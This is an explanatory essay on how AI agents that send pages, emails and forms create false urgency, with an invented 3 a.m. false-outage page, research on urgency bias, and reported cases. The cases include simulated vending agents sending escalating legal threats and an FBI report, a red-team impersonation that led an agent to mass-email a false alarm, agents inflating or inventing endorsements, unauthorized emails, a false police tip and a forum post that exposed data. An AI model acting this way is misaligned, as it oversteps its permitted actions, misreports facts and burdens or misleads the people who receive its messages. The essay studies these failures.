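# How messages from AI agents create false urgency

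## How can a message be an action with consequences of its own?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to plan and take steps towards a goal. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as search the web, edit a file or send an email. A plain chatbot can draft a letter, but an agent with the right tool can also send it, often without anyone checking the draft. Much of the concern about agents focuses on the computer systems they can alter, but an agent that can't alter any may still be able to send messages. A message can wake an engineer, cause a morning of meetings or set a team looking for a fault that does not exist.

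Tools that let AI agents act are spreading quickly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools by whether they let an agent perceive (read data), reason (analyse it) or act (modify something outside the agent). Sending an email counts as action, as do editing files and steering drones. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of estimated use rose from 27% to 65%. Stein based these estimates on downloads, which don't measure how often agents call each tool, and developers may install a tool only to try it. The sorting follows a scheme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* lists "human interaction" as one type of action, with phone calls as the only example, but puts calendars under "software extensions", although most calendar entries are meant to get people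 to meet.

A communicative action directly results in a person receiving a message, such as a page, ticket, email, meeting invitation or web form. An executing action directly changes a system, for example by deleting a file, deploying code or making a payment. The distinction blurs a little because a ticket is also a record in a database, but it helps to imagine that nobody ever reads the message. A deleted file stays deleted even if nobody notices, whereas an unread ticket changes nothing beyond that record.

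*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, while agents can cause it directly, for instance by hacking a website. A message from an agent fits neither description well, because the agent sends it without a prompt from the recipient, but the recipient then acts on it. An agent can therefore affect the world through the people it contacts, a route that its permissions over systems don't cover.

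### Pages, tickets and severity levels

Companies that run online services already have elaborate systems for alerting people to problems, and an agent with messaging tools can use all of them. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for the engineers who keep services running, sorts alerts by where they are sent. A ticket goes into a work queue, an email alert goes to an email address, and a page goes to the pager or phone of whoever is on duty.

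Engineers call that duty being on call. They take turns, often with a second person as backup for pages the first one misses. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services customers use directly and thirty minutes for less time-sensitive ones, and these times apply at night too.

A priority label, which shows how soon someone should handle a problem, usually determines whether the problem triggers a page or a ticket. PagerDuty, which sells paging software, gives examples in its *Alerting Principles*. A live service that fails 75% of requests warrants a high-priority page at any hour. A disk that will be full in 48 hours can wait for business hours, and a security certificate that expires in a week needs attention at some point. Nobody should get a phone notification about a successful software release.

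Severity levels describe how bad a problem is rather than how soon someone must act, though in practice severity tends to determine urgency. They are usually written as SEV and a number, with the lowest number for the worst cases. The software company Atlassian uses three levels, while PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* has five, from a critical failure that calls for a public announcement down to a cosmetic bug. Rootly's *What Are SEV Levels?* explains that the number determines who gets paged, how quickly, and whether the leadership hears about it. PagerDuty also lets its staff take riskier steps to resolve a more severe incident, and its *What is an Incident?* compares the change of mentality to going from peacetime to wartime.

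Meeting invitations don't wake anyone, but they take time from everyone invited, and a one-hour meeting with six people uses six hours of work time. NIST lists managing emails and calendars among the emerging uses of agents. According to Stein, an unofficial Google Calendar tool for agents appeared online in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added one to their own chatbots.

### A page at 3 a.m.

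Suppose an online shop sets an agent to watch its card payments overnight. The agent can read the payment system's measurements and logs. It cannot restart anything, change a setting or move money. It can page the engineer on call, because the shop wants to hear about trouble. (Agents have sent unwarranted messages to real people too, but an invented case makes every link visible.)

At 2:58 a backup job slows payments from half a second to six seconds. By 3:00 the job has finished and payments run normally. From those two minutes of data, an agent wrongly concludes that the payment system is down and opens a SEV-1 incident. PagerDuty's *Incidents* documents functions that let an agent create an incident, set its urgency and add more people to it. One of the sample instructions is to create a high-urgency incident titled "Payment gateway down".

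When an agent sends a false SEV-1 alert, the engineer's phone rings, and paging apps are designed to be hard to sleep through. Rootly offers audible alerts that override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting, and PagerDuty's *Configurable Service Settings* advises several tiers of noisy notifications that continue until the engineer acknowledges them. In *Optimize for MTTBTB (Mean Time to Back to Bed)*, Lindsey (2020) describes having to debug a complex system while dazed, with stress hormones spiking. If the company follows PagerDuty's scheme, a SEV-1 also brings in an incident commander to coordinate the response and calls for a public notice, so the alert wakes a second person and then a third, who tells customers about an outage that is not happening.

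At 3:07 the engineer opens a laptop and finds that the graphs look normal. Often that would settle the matter, but the page reported an outage at the highest severity level, and graphs can lag. It also isn't obvious that an agent wrote the page, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined don't disclose by default that they are AI. The engineer notices that a colleague released new code the evening before. Reversing a recent release is a standard remedy when it may be to blame, and engineers don't wait for proof in an emergency, so the engineer reverses it. The release had fixed a bug that charged some customers twice. Reversing it brings the bug back, and by breakfast forty people have been double-charged.

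Google's account of on-call work makes this sequence plausible. According to the account, engineers under stress act quickly and from habit instead of thinking deliberately, and they become prone to blame a new alert on a familiar cause. This is based on general research on stress and judgement and includes no count of bad decisions after night-time pages, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

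The work continues the next day. Google puts the average incident at six hours of work, including finding the cause, fixing the problem and writing a review, and the engineer's planned project is delayed in the meantime. A false alarm might take less time, or it might take more because the engineer is looking for the cause of something that did not happen.

An auditor who then checks the payment system's permissions log will find several thousand reads and no changes under the agent's name. The reversed release is under the engineer's name. The agent did write to the paging service, which keeps its own record. PagerDuty treats paging as a kind of writing. According to PagerDuty's *Write Tools*, its connection for agents is read-only until someone starts it with a setting that enables changes. Restrictions on the payment system don't apply to these changes, which are to PagerDuty's own records.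 The engineer made a poor decision, and so did the shop when it let two minutes of data justify a SEV-1. But without the page, everyone would have slept and the fix would still be in place.

### Who pays for a message

In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what a newspaper cost them. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints the essay's main passages.

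A message takes its recipient's time and effort and displaces other work. Human senders have reasons to limit that burden, because a colleague who calls an engineer at 3 a.m. is awake too and has to face the engineer later at work. An agent needs only one function call, whether it is declaring a SEV-1 incident or filing a ticket, and it can write to a thousand people almost as easily as to one. Stein raises the possibility that agents with phone and browser tools could flood emergency lines and government websites, but describes structural risks of this sort as mostly theoretical so far.

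Default settings can make an urgent message easier to send than a non-urgent one. Most integrations with PagerDuty produce critical alerts unless someone configures them otherwise, according to PagerDuty's *Dynamic Notifications*, and an urgency that the sender sets when triggering an incident overrides the receiving team's setting for its service. Mintlify's *create_incident*, a documentation page for PagerDuty's agent tool, gives "high" as the default urgency. Its example of a minimal request reports a certificate that expires in seven days and omits the urgency. The incident would therefore go out as high urgency, although PagerDuty's own alerting principles assign low priority to that case.

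Simon proposed that a new computer or department relieves an organisation's attention only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". The overnight agent passes this test if we only count words, because it read thousands of measurements and wrote one sentence. But that sentence was false, and its label made it the first thing three people had to deal with that night. Simon's remark about fast talkers fits the case better. People cope with them, Simon observed, by putting off the decision until they have found the flaw in the argument. Simon's father had a rule for this: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." A page at the highest severity rules out that defence, because the recipient has to act before there is time to check.

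### Three ways for urgency to be false

A message creates false urgency when it makes its recipient treat a matter as more pressing than the facts warrant. The page in the example is the clearest case, because there was no outage. Checking the data again would have caught the mistake. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, recommends alerting only after a condition has lasted a few minutes, since short spikes often clear up on their own.

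A real problem can also be able to wait. An agent that pages someone at night about the disk that will fill up in 48 hours has misjudged the priority, even though its facts are correct. Checking again would only confirm that the disk is filling. The agent doesn't know how long the company can safely leave the problem, and that may not appear in any measurement.

A message can also create false urgency when the problem is real and pressing but the recipient can do nothing about it. PagerDuty sends an incident to whoever is responsible for the service that the sender names, so an agent that names the wrong service wakes the wrong team. The timing can also be wrong. If only the bank can repair a fault, and its support desk opens at eight, a call at three in the morning wakes someone who can do nothing until the desk opens. Google asks people who write alert rules to consider whether the recipient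 can act and whether others are already getting pages for the same issue. Misdirected urgency is easy to overlook afterwards because a reviewer will find that the problem was real.

### The cost of saying nothing

Delaying an urgent message can also do harm. A service that promises to work 99.99% of the time may be down for about 13 minutes in a quarter. If the payment system really had failed at 3 a.m. and the agent had held the news until eight, the shop would have used up more than five years of allowed downtime in one night. *How to manage alerts*, guidance from the UK's Government Digital Service, warns that people may overlook or filter out alerts sent only by email or chat. PagerDuty tells employees to trigger a response if they are unsure whether a problem needs one, and to choose the higher severity level if they hesitate between two. Google is more cautious about automatic alerts,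 which it says should almost never go out merely because "something seems a bit weird".

A simple calculation shows why both pieces of advice can be sound. Let *p* be the probability that a problem is real and needs action now, *H* the harm that acting now would prevent, and *C* the harm done by interrupting someone with a page. Considered on its own, a page is worth sending when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If an outage until morning would cost $20,000 and waking the engineer does harm equivalent to $500, the break-even probability is 2.5%. At that rate, 39 of every 40 pages would wake an engineer unnecessarily.

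Judging each false page singly overlooks how it reduces the value of the next real one. Google reports that people who get too many pages begin to skim or ignore them, including real ones. PagerDuty wrote its when-in-doubt rule for employees, who answer to colleagues and can raise only so many false alarms at night, but an agent can apply the same rule to every dip in every graph.

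## What have AI agents done when they could contact people?

The overnight page was an invented example. In the documented cases below, agents sent emails, filled in web forms and posted on a forum, but none paged anyone. Several sent false claims or unwanted mail to real people. False urgency appears in only two of the cases, a simulation and a laboratory study whose participants were trying to make agents misbehave.

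### Emergencies in a simulated shop

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a small business to run. Each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. It could search the web, write emails and give orders to a second agent, which stood in for a human worker and restocked the machine. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

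Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent had ordered goods and received a delivery date by email. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived, although they could still come later in the day, and its attempt to restock failed. Instead of waiting for the email confirming their arrival, it searched the web for ways to reach a chief executive in an emergency. It also wrote to an "Executive Team" that business failure was imminent, with a subject line that began with "URGENT". It had misread the rules as well, believing that the business would end after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees.

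The agent then declared the business closed. The simulation went on deducting $2 a day, so the agent wrote to all departments about an "EMERGENCY" and finally to the FBI's internet crime centre about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". By its own count the thieves had taken $24. (Whether an agent should ever report real wrongdoing to the authorities is a separate question. Here there was none.)

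Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, checked its stock once, before an order from a supplier arrived, and from then on acted as if the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, at first giving 30 days' notice of legal action. The notice periods shrank until one subject line began "FINAL 1-SECOND NOTICE". That email demanded $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order that the supplier had delivered.

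None of these messages reached a real supplier or the real FBI, but nothing in the simulation stopped the agents from sending them. Haiku's agent kept making threats until the daily fee had used up its funds. Sonnet's agent eventually stopped using its tools and refused each automatic prompt to continue.

The same mistake about deliveries led other models to fail more quietly. An agent running on o3-mini looked for someone to contact about its missing goods, then stopped using the correct format for calling tools and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro announced that the business was nearly out of money when it still had about half its starting balance. Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down because their memory had filled up, and found almost no correlation (0.17) between the date an agent's memory filled up and the date it broke down.

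Checking the stock again would have corrected Haiku's factual error, but its wording is harder to excuse. Recipients normally take a shorter deadline to mean that something has got worse, yet little had changed for Haiku except that it had paid another day's fee and sent another email. Its urgency grew from its own earlier messages. A similar agent that could set priority labels might well escalate from a ticket to a SEV-1 page without any new facts.

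These models are old now, and it is hard to tell from later tests whether newer ones write more calmly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that run vending machines, mentions two successors to Vending-Bench: Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena where several agents compete. It also says such tests mainly measure an agent's economic results, which reveal little about why it did well or badly. An agent could make more money than Sonnet did and still threaten its suppliers. The better evidence on newer models comes from settings where they wrote to real people.

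### An emergency supplied by an impostor

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, computers and access to a chat server, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to make them fail. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. Unlike the vending agents, they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. The team scheduled regular check-ins at which the agents could start work unprompted, but the agents rarely used them.

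A person raised the false alarm in this study. An agent called Ash belonged to a researcher named Chris. Discord, the chat program, lets users change their display names, and another researcher had already posed as Chris to see whether Ash would obey. In a channel where Ash had dealt with the impostor before, it noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused, but in a new private channel it accepted the name.

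Natalie Shapira later used the same trick, writing to Ash as Chris and claiming that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. Shapira told Ash to warn every email contact it had and to ask other agents to write about the matter on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ash sent the warning to its whole mailing list and beyond and, according to a heading in the study's logs, contacted more than 52 agents. It couldn't post on Moltbook, but only because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

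Shapira and colleagues treat this as a case of libel because they wanted to know whether agents pass on damaging claims about people. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so the message probably harmed no living person's reputation. But it was also an effective false alarm. Within minutes, several participants in the study were asking Shapira about Ash's urgent message. This is the only reaction time recorded in these cases, and it comes from people who already knew the agent and may have been curious about what it was doing.

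It is less clear that urgency made Ash comply, because the researchers didn't try the same request without an emergency. Ash also complied in the earlier test, when the false Chris asked it to delete its own memory and instructions and hand over administrative access, and the account of that test mentions no emergency. Ash's mistake about who was giving the orders may have been enough both times. The emergency mattered more to the people who read the email, because it gave them a reason to respond at once.

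The laboratory was also easier to abuse than a careful installation would be. The team placed no restrictions on the agents' tools and ignored the software's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. Even so, some attempts failed, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The result shows that an agent can turn one person's lie into dozens of urgent messages under a name the recipients know, but it doesn't show how often an agent would do so.

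### False claims without an alarm

Most of the false messages that reached real people did not claim there was an emergency. The largest batch came from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. Its agents, which are built on several companies' models, share a group chat and pursue goals that their operators set. Each agent has an email account and a computer with internet access.

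One goal for a group of AI agents in 2025 was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. One agent built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and the agents running on Claude models began promoting it to charities. For another goal, they made a daily word puzzle and wrote to games journalists about it. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky counts about 300 attempted emails in two weeks, most of them with factual errors. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

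The errors grew as the agents repeated them to one another. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and two of its representatives separately turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Later emails said that Heifer had tested the tool, then that Heifer had adopted it, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it was "deploying globally". Opus had both the rejection and the supposed validation in its notes, and used the more flattering one. The false claims about the puzzle did not start with a misread reply. The first few emails were mostly accurate, and the agents usually began inventing things after five to ten emails, including testimonials from players who did not exist.

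Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' written reasoning, and says that "doublethink" is the most obvious explanation. The agents' goals probably contributed too, since endorsements help to win over strangers, and nobody checked the drafts. However, all seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were truthful, while GPT-5 invented endorsements in some of its seven. Seven emails each is a small sample for ranking models, especially since the Claude agents became less accurate the more they wrote.

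An agent can produce a false message without trying to persuade anyone. In an automated test at Anthropic on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model submitted: "I may have information regarding this case." The model also claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

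The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. The police called the delay unacceptable and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve grieving families and investigators with work to do.

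Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar incidents as minimal. The company attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, where a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the tip very well. The instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't ban forms in general, so the model had no restriction to work around. It seems more likely that whoever wrote the list was thinking of damage to accounts, money and data, and didn't think a short message to a stranger needed a rule.

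Besides the false homicide tip, Anthropic's tests produced 20 visa applications on a US government website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Officials had not processed any of them when the problem was discovered. In response, Anthropic changed how it trains its models and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

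Nobody acted on the false message in those cases, but an employee at Meta did act on one in 2026. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes the incident, drawing on reporting by The Information. One employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without authorisation. A second employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours, employees without the right permissions could reach systems that held sensitive company and user data. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. A spokesperson said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

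This is the simplest form of the side channel. The agent only published some text, and a person with the necessary permissions acted on it. Unlike the engineer in the invented example, the second employee could see that an agent had written the text, because the post was labeled as AI-generated, but the label didn't prevent the mistake. The reports don't establish why the second employee trusted the answer, though it may have helped that the answer appeared where colleagues answer each other's questions.

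The post did not create false urgency, however. The Decoder mentions no deadline or warning in it, and the urgency that followed was real because the data was exposed. An agent can lead people to do something harmful without hurrying them, simply by giving a confident answer to a routine question.

### Mail that nobody asked for

A message can also be a burden even when it is accurate and calm. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents in the AI Village had a new goal of doing random acts of kindness, and several took this to mean sending thank-you emails. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the experiment's public logs to reconstruct how one of these emails was sent. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 chose Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, and found an email address in the records of a code change on GitHub. It needed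 several attempts to enter the address, the subject and six paragraphs of praise. It then checked that the email had been sent by confirming that the number of emails in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

That count measured kindness in a way that didn't depend on what Pike thought of the email. Pike was furious and wrote publicly that he couldn't remember being so angry. The email was open about coming from an AI, and that openness was part of why it caused offence. The agent had already thanked two other well-known programmers that morning. An agent running on GPT-5.2 wrote to the staff of an educational charity and told them they did not need to reply.

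Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, replied to Willison that the operators had changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited emails, and had also messaged them with the same instruction. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little time but admitted that the change should have come earlier, when the agents were writing to charities. The Village had published an account of those earlier, largely false emails in November, but the agents could still write to strangers until a recipient complained loudly in December. Binksmith said the agents were "taking it on board", which was a good early sign, but he was reporting on the first day.

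Willison thought the Village had drawn the wrong lesson in November by focusing on the factual errors. In his view, all agents make mistakes, and the real fault was letting them email strangers without human review. At first he also thought changing the prompt was a poor remedy, since the operators could simply disable the email accounts. But removing the email tool would not have been enough by itself, because the agents had unrestricted use of a web browser and could have registered for new accounts elsewhere.

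Some unwanted messages come from loosely worded instructions. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had said when to stop. After several days of revisions, the researchers settled on having it answer only unread emails. Claude Opus 4.6 and the assistant made by the startup Instinct have also reportedly sent unauthorised emails. These reports are weak evidence about urgency, because an unauthorised email can still be truthful and unhurried.

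### Reassurance at the wrong moment

An agent can also make something seem less urgent than it is. At the software company JetBrains, an assistant in the workplace chat program Slack reassured staff during a fire alarm. This was a mistake even if the alarm turned out to be a drill, because people have to decide whether to leave before they know. Leaving takes a few minutes and staying in a fire can be fatal, so even a very small probability of fire is reason enough to leave. A chat assistant can't detect smoke, and it needs far better evidence to tell people to stay than to tell them to leave.

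The case shows why agents shouldn't be judged only by how rarely they raise false alarms. An agent that dismissed every alarm as a drill would do well on that measure but would miss a real emergency.

### How much the cases can support

The Philadelphia tip is the hardest case to classify. A detective would normally give priority to a new witness to a murder, so the tip might have created false urgency if a detective had read it. But it asked for contact only if the information was relevant, and nobody acted on it, so it fits better with the false claims. The Village's emails exaggerated how good a product was, not how soon the reader had to respond. That leaves the vending agents and Ash as examples of false urgency, but no real person received the vending agents' messages, and a researcher invented the emergency in Ash's case. In none of the cases did an agent in ordinary use, without a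 human's prompting, alarm a real person over nothing.

This could mean that such messages are rare, or that they seldom become public. In an ordinary workplace, a needless ticket or a page about a passing fault is an internal nuisance that few companies would announce. The known cases became public because the Village publishes its agents' activity, Anthropic chose to disclose its tests, and the Meta incident was serious enough to reach the press.

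We also can't calculate from these cases how often agents create false urgency. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that failures were possible, not to estimate how often they occur. The Village's 300 emails are the closest to a proper sample, but the agents that sent them had an ambitious goal, strangers to persuade, and no one reviewing their messages. A company that uses an agent to watch its servers would instead need to know how many messages the agent marked urgent, how many of those deserved the label, and how many real emergencies it failed to report.

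The cases show that little prevented an agent's mistakes from reaching people. Most of the Village's emails never arrived because their addresses were invented, the police site's records listed the tip as spam, and an unrelated suspension kept Ash off Moltbook. The sender's side caught none of these messages before they went out. When a message did get through, the outcome depended on what the recipient did with it.

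## What does an urgent message do to the person who receives it?

Someone who receives an urgent message has to notice it, stop other work, judge how soon it needs a response, and decide whether to put it ahead of other tasks. Later they have to return to what they were doing. Psychologists have studied each of these steps, though rarely all in one experiment. False urgency can do harm at any step, even if the recipient eventually realizes the message wasn't urgent.

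### Noticing the message

The earliest reactions to urgency take a fraction of a second. Participants in *Urgency forces stimulus-driven action by overcoming cognitive control* (Poth, 2021) and *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks* (Krause and Poth, 2025) did simple tasks in which an obvious feature could point to the wrong answer. In one task, they had to respond to a shape's colour and ignore its position. In another, they compared numbers printed in different sizes, and the smaller number could be printed larger.

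When hurried participants had only about a quarter of a second to take in what they saw, they did worse than chance. Guessing would have put them at chance, so the obvious feature must have led them to wrong answers. With slightly more time, they were almost always right. The 2021 experiments had only six participants each, but later experiments found the same pattern in three more tasks.

This effect might help explain why people react to a red label or the word "URGENT" before they react to the rest of the message. It is far too brief to explain why an engineer reverses a software release several minutes after being paged.

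### Judging how soon to act

Recipients tend to think that senders are in more of a hurry than they are. Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, call this the email urgency bias and tested it in eight experiments with 4,004 participants. In the first, 739 employees in Spain recalled non-urgent emails they had either received from colleagues or sent to them outside working hours. On average, recipients rated their colleagues' expectation of an immediate answer at 3.64 out of 7, while senders rated their own at 2.63. The two groups were not writing to each other and may have remembered different kinds of email. Later experiments avoided that problem by giving everyone the same imaginary situation, but this was less realistic.

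In one study, 603 full-time employees in the US imagined sending or receiving a work question at the weekend. Describing the question as urgent raised the average rating from 3.72 to 5.45. Being the recipient instead of the sender raised it from 4.27 to 4.87, so the word "urgent" had almost three times as much effect as the person's role. Giurge and Bohns expected the gap between senders and recipients to depend on urgency but found no clear difference. An agent that wrongly marks a message as urgent may therefore be exaggerating to someone who would have overestimated the urgency anyway.

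The researchers measured what people thought, not how quickly they replied. When the sender of a non-urgent email added a brief note about when a reply was needed, recipients felt less pressure to answer out of hours. An agent could add such a note to every message, and it may need to. It might finish a routine report at 11 p.m. and send it immediately, and a recipient used to human colleagues could take the late hour as a sign of urgency.

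People can also feel hurried without having less time. *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, a 2025 study in which people planned routes on maps, compared three kinds of time pressure: less time, forced waiting, and a sense of urgency. Only the sense of urgency made participants feel more stressed and more pressed for time. This is the closest of these experiments to false urgency, because the pressure came from how the task was presented and not from the time available. The effect on performance is less clear, because urgent messages and feelings of stress were linked to performance in opposite directions. The researchers had not expected this result and think others should try to replicate it.

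Hurrying can make people slightly worse at telling good options from bad ones. In *Under Pressure*, a small brain-imaging study from 2011, participants answered only about a tenth of a second faster under high urgency than under low urgency, but they made more mistakes. They accepted 17% of gambles that would lose money on average, compared with 13% under low urgency, and 68% of favourable gambles, compared with 76%. Both kinds of mistake increased, so urgency had not simply made them more reckless or more cautious.

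A hurried person may also be more likely to accept the default option. According to the University of Illinois, White and Jiang found that defaults influence people less when they have time to deliberate. A fix suggested in an alert is similar to a default because it saves the engineer the effort of thinking of an alternative, but it isn't quite one, since nothing happens until the engineer carries it out.

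Pressure can also backfire. Delve's *Limited-time offers are limits on free will* describes research on limited-time shopping offers in which customers' engagement dropped at the 30-minute mark. Mukherjee, one of the researchers, says people suspected "some kind of rip-off". An engineer who ignores a suspicious page takes a bigger risk than a customer who ignores a suspicious offer, because the page may be about a real outage.

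### Choosing what to do first

People often have good reasons to do an urgent task before an important one. The urgent task may be easier or have a more certain reward, or they may plan to do the important one afterwards. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) tested whether a short deadline attracts people to a task even without those reasons.

In one experiment, which the Press Herald describes, 124 people chose between writing one product review for three Hershey's Kisses and another for five. When neither review had a deadline, 13.3% chose the three chocolates, according to *Mere Urgency Effect* in the marketing newsletter Why We Buy. Another group heard that the review for three chocolates was due within 10 minutes and the review for five within 24 hours, and 31% of them chose the three.

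In experiments on urgency, participants tended to choose an urgent task over one with a larger reward, even though the short deadline gave them no practical reason to do so. Government Executive's *'Urgency Bias' Is Killing Your Productivity* (2018) reports that the tasks were equally easy and took about three minutes, so 10 minutes was plenty. Participants could do only one task, so choosing the urgent one meant giving up the larger reward. The researchers saw the same tendency with money, when some people chose a $20 gift card over a $25 one.

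More than two-thirds of the people with deadlines still chose the five chocolates, so the deadline changed only some people's choices. People who felt busy were more likely to choose the urgent task. That is a bad sign for workplaces where agents send many messages, because the people who receive the most are probably also the busiest. But reminding participants of the larger reward made them more likely to choose it. Stating in an alert what would happen if the recipient waited until morning might help in a similar way, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test alerts.

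In a second paper by Zhu, described by Medical Xpress (2018), people saw a task as harder when its deadline was further away, and were more likely to put it off or give up. People could therefore neglect a long project both because a new alert attracts their attention and because the distant deadline makes the project seem harder than it is.

In a master's thesis, *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, Wu (2024) found that people can give too little weight to urgency. Participants played a game in which each round offered six tasks with different deadlines and point values, and there wasn't enough time to complete them all. They could earn a bonus of up to $1. In the first experiment, the 239 people left after Wu excluded those who did worse than chance tended to favour valuable tasks so heavily that they missed deadlines and lost points. People who could plan the whole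 order in advance balanced value and deadlines better and came close to the best possible score. A second experiment also found that people gave too much weight to value.

Wu concludes that the mere urgency effect did not replicate and suggests possible reasons. The rewards in the original experiments differed only slightly, such as 12 cents against 16, while the tasks in the game were worth from about 50 to 450 points. A long list of tasks may also have made each deadline feel less pressing, and the instructions told players to earn as many points as possible.

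Wu's experiment differed from the original ones. In Wu's game, missing a deadline meant losing the points for that task, so players often had good reason to do urgent tasks first, whereas the deadline in the chocolate experiment didn't matter at all. Wu's results are therefore weak evidence of how people respond to false deadlines, but they do suggest that people can resist urgency when they can see what each task is worth. Someone who gets a SEV-1 page rarely has that information, because the page shows a severity level but not the value of the work it displaces.

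### Returning to the interrupted work

Interruptions can make people work faster. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager who had just returned from holiday. Each participant answered three sets of 12 emails, one of them without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message every two minutes, and they had to respond at once. In one of these sets the supervisor asked about human resources, and in the other about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

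The table shows the average results. The ratings run from 1 to 20.

| Measure | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Errors in emails | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.49 | 29.17 | 30.16 |
| Stress | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |
| Time pressure | 11.02 | 12.69 | 12.17 |
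| Effort | 9.50 | 11.04 | 11.52 |

In a study by Mark and colleagues, participants spent about 10% less time on emails when someone kept interrupting them with questions, and they made no more errors. Their stress ratings rose by about a third. The researchers suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. It didn't seem to matter whether the questions were related to the work, although people in an earlier field study had said that related interruptions helped them.

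The faster times leave out the minutes that participants spent answering the supervisor, so they don't mean that interruptions save an employer money. Each set also lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would get used to the interruptions or become more stressed over weeks. And participants could prepare for the questions, which came every two minutes, while someone who receives a single unexpected page has no chance to adjust.

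*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper co-written by Marsh, reports by contrast that interruptions made tasks take longer but did not affect stress, pressure or flow. The difference might depend on the work. People can write shorter emails when pressed for time, but they can't always shorten a calculation or a search for a fault. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that every interruption adds a fixed number of minutes, or that people are unharmed because they still finish on time.

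Getting back to work takes time too. Giurge and Bohns cite research in which employees took an average of 64 seconds to resume work after dealing with new emails, and another study in which people did about two other small things before returning to the interrupted task. In Wu's second experiment, people who could leave a task half-finished earned 72% of the available points, compared with 80% for those who had to finish each task before starting another. The more often people switched, the fewer points they tended to earn. Switching never had a benefit in that game, but leaving a project to deal with a real outage often does.

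In an interview with Gallup, Mark said that people are as likely to interrupt themselves as to be interrupted by someone else. Researchers who want to measure how much an agent's messages disrupt work would need to know how often the recipients would have switched tasks without them.

### When the sender is an AI agent

In these experiments, the senders were people or the researchers themselves, and most participants were students, online workers or office employees. They were choosing between small rewards, imagining emails or doing practice tasks. Nobody was on call or could cause an outage by making the wrong decision. The results show how an urgent message can affect people, but not how large the effect of an agent's message would be. That depends partly on whether people trust a machine more or less than a colleague.

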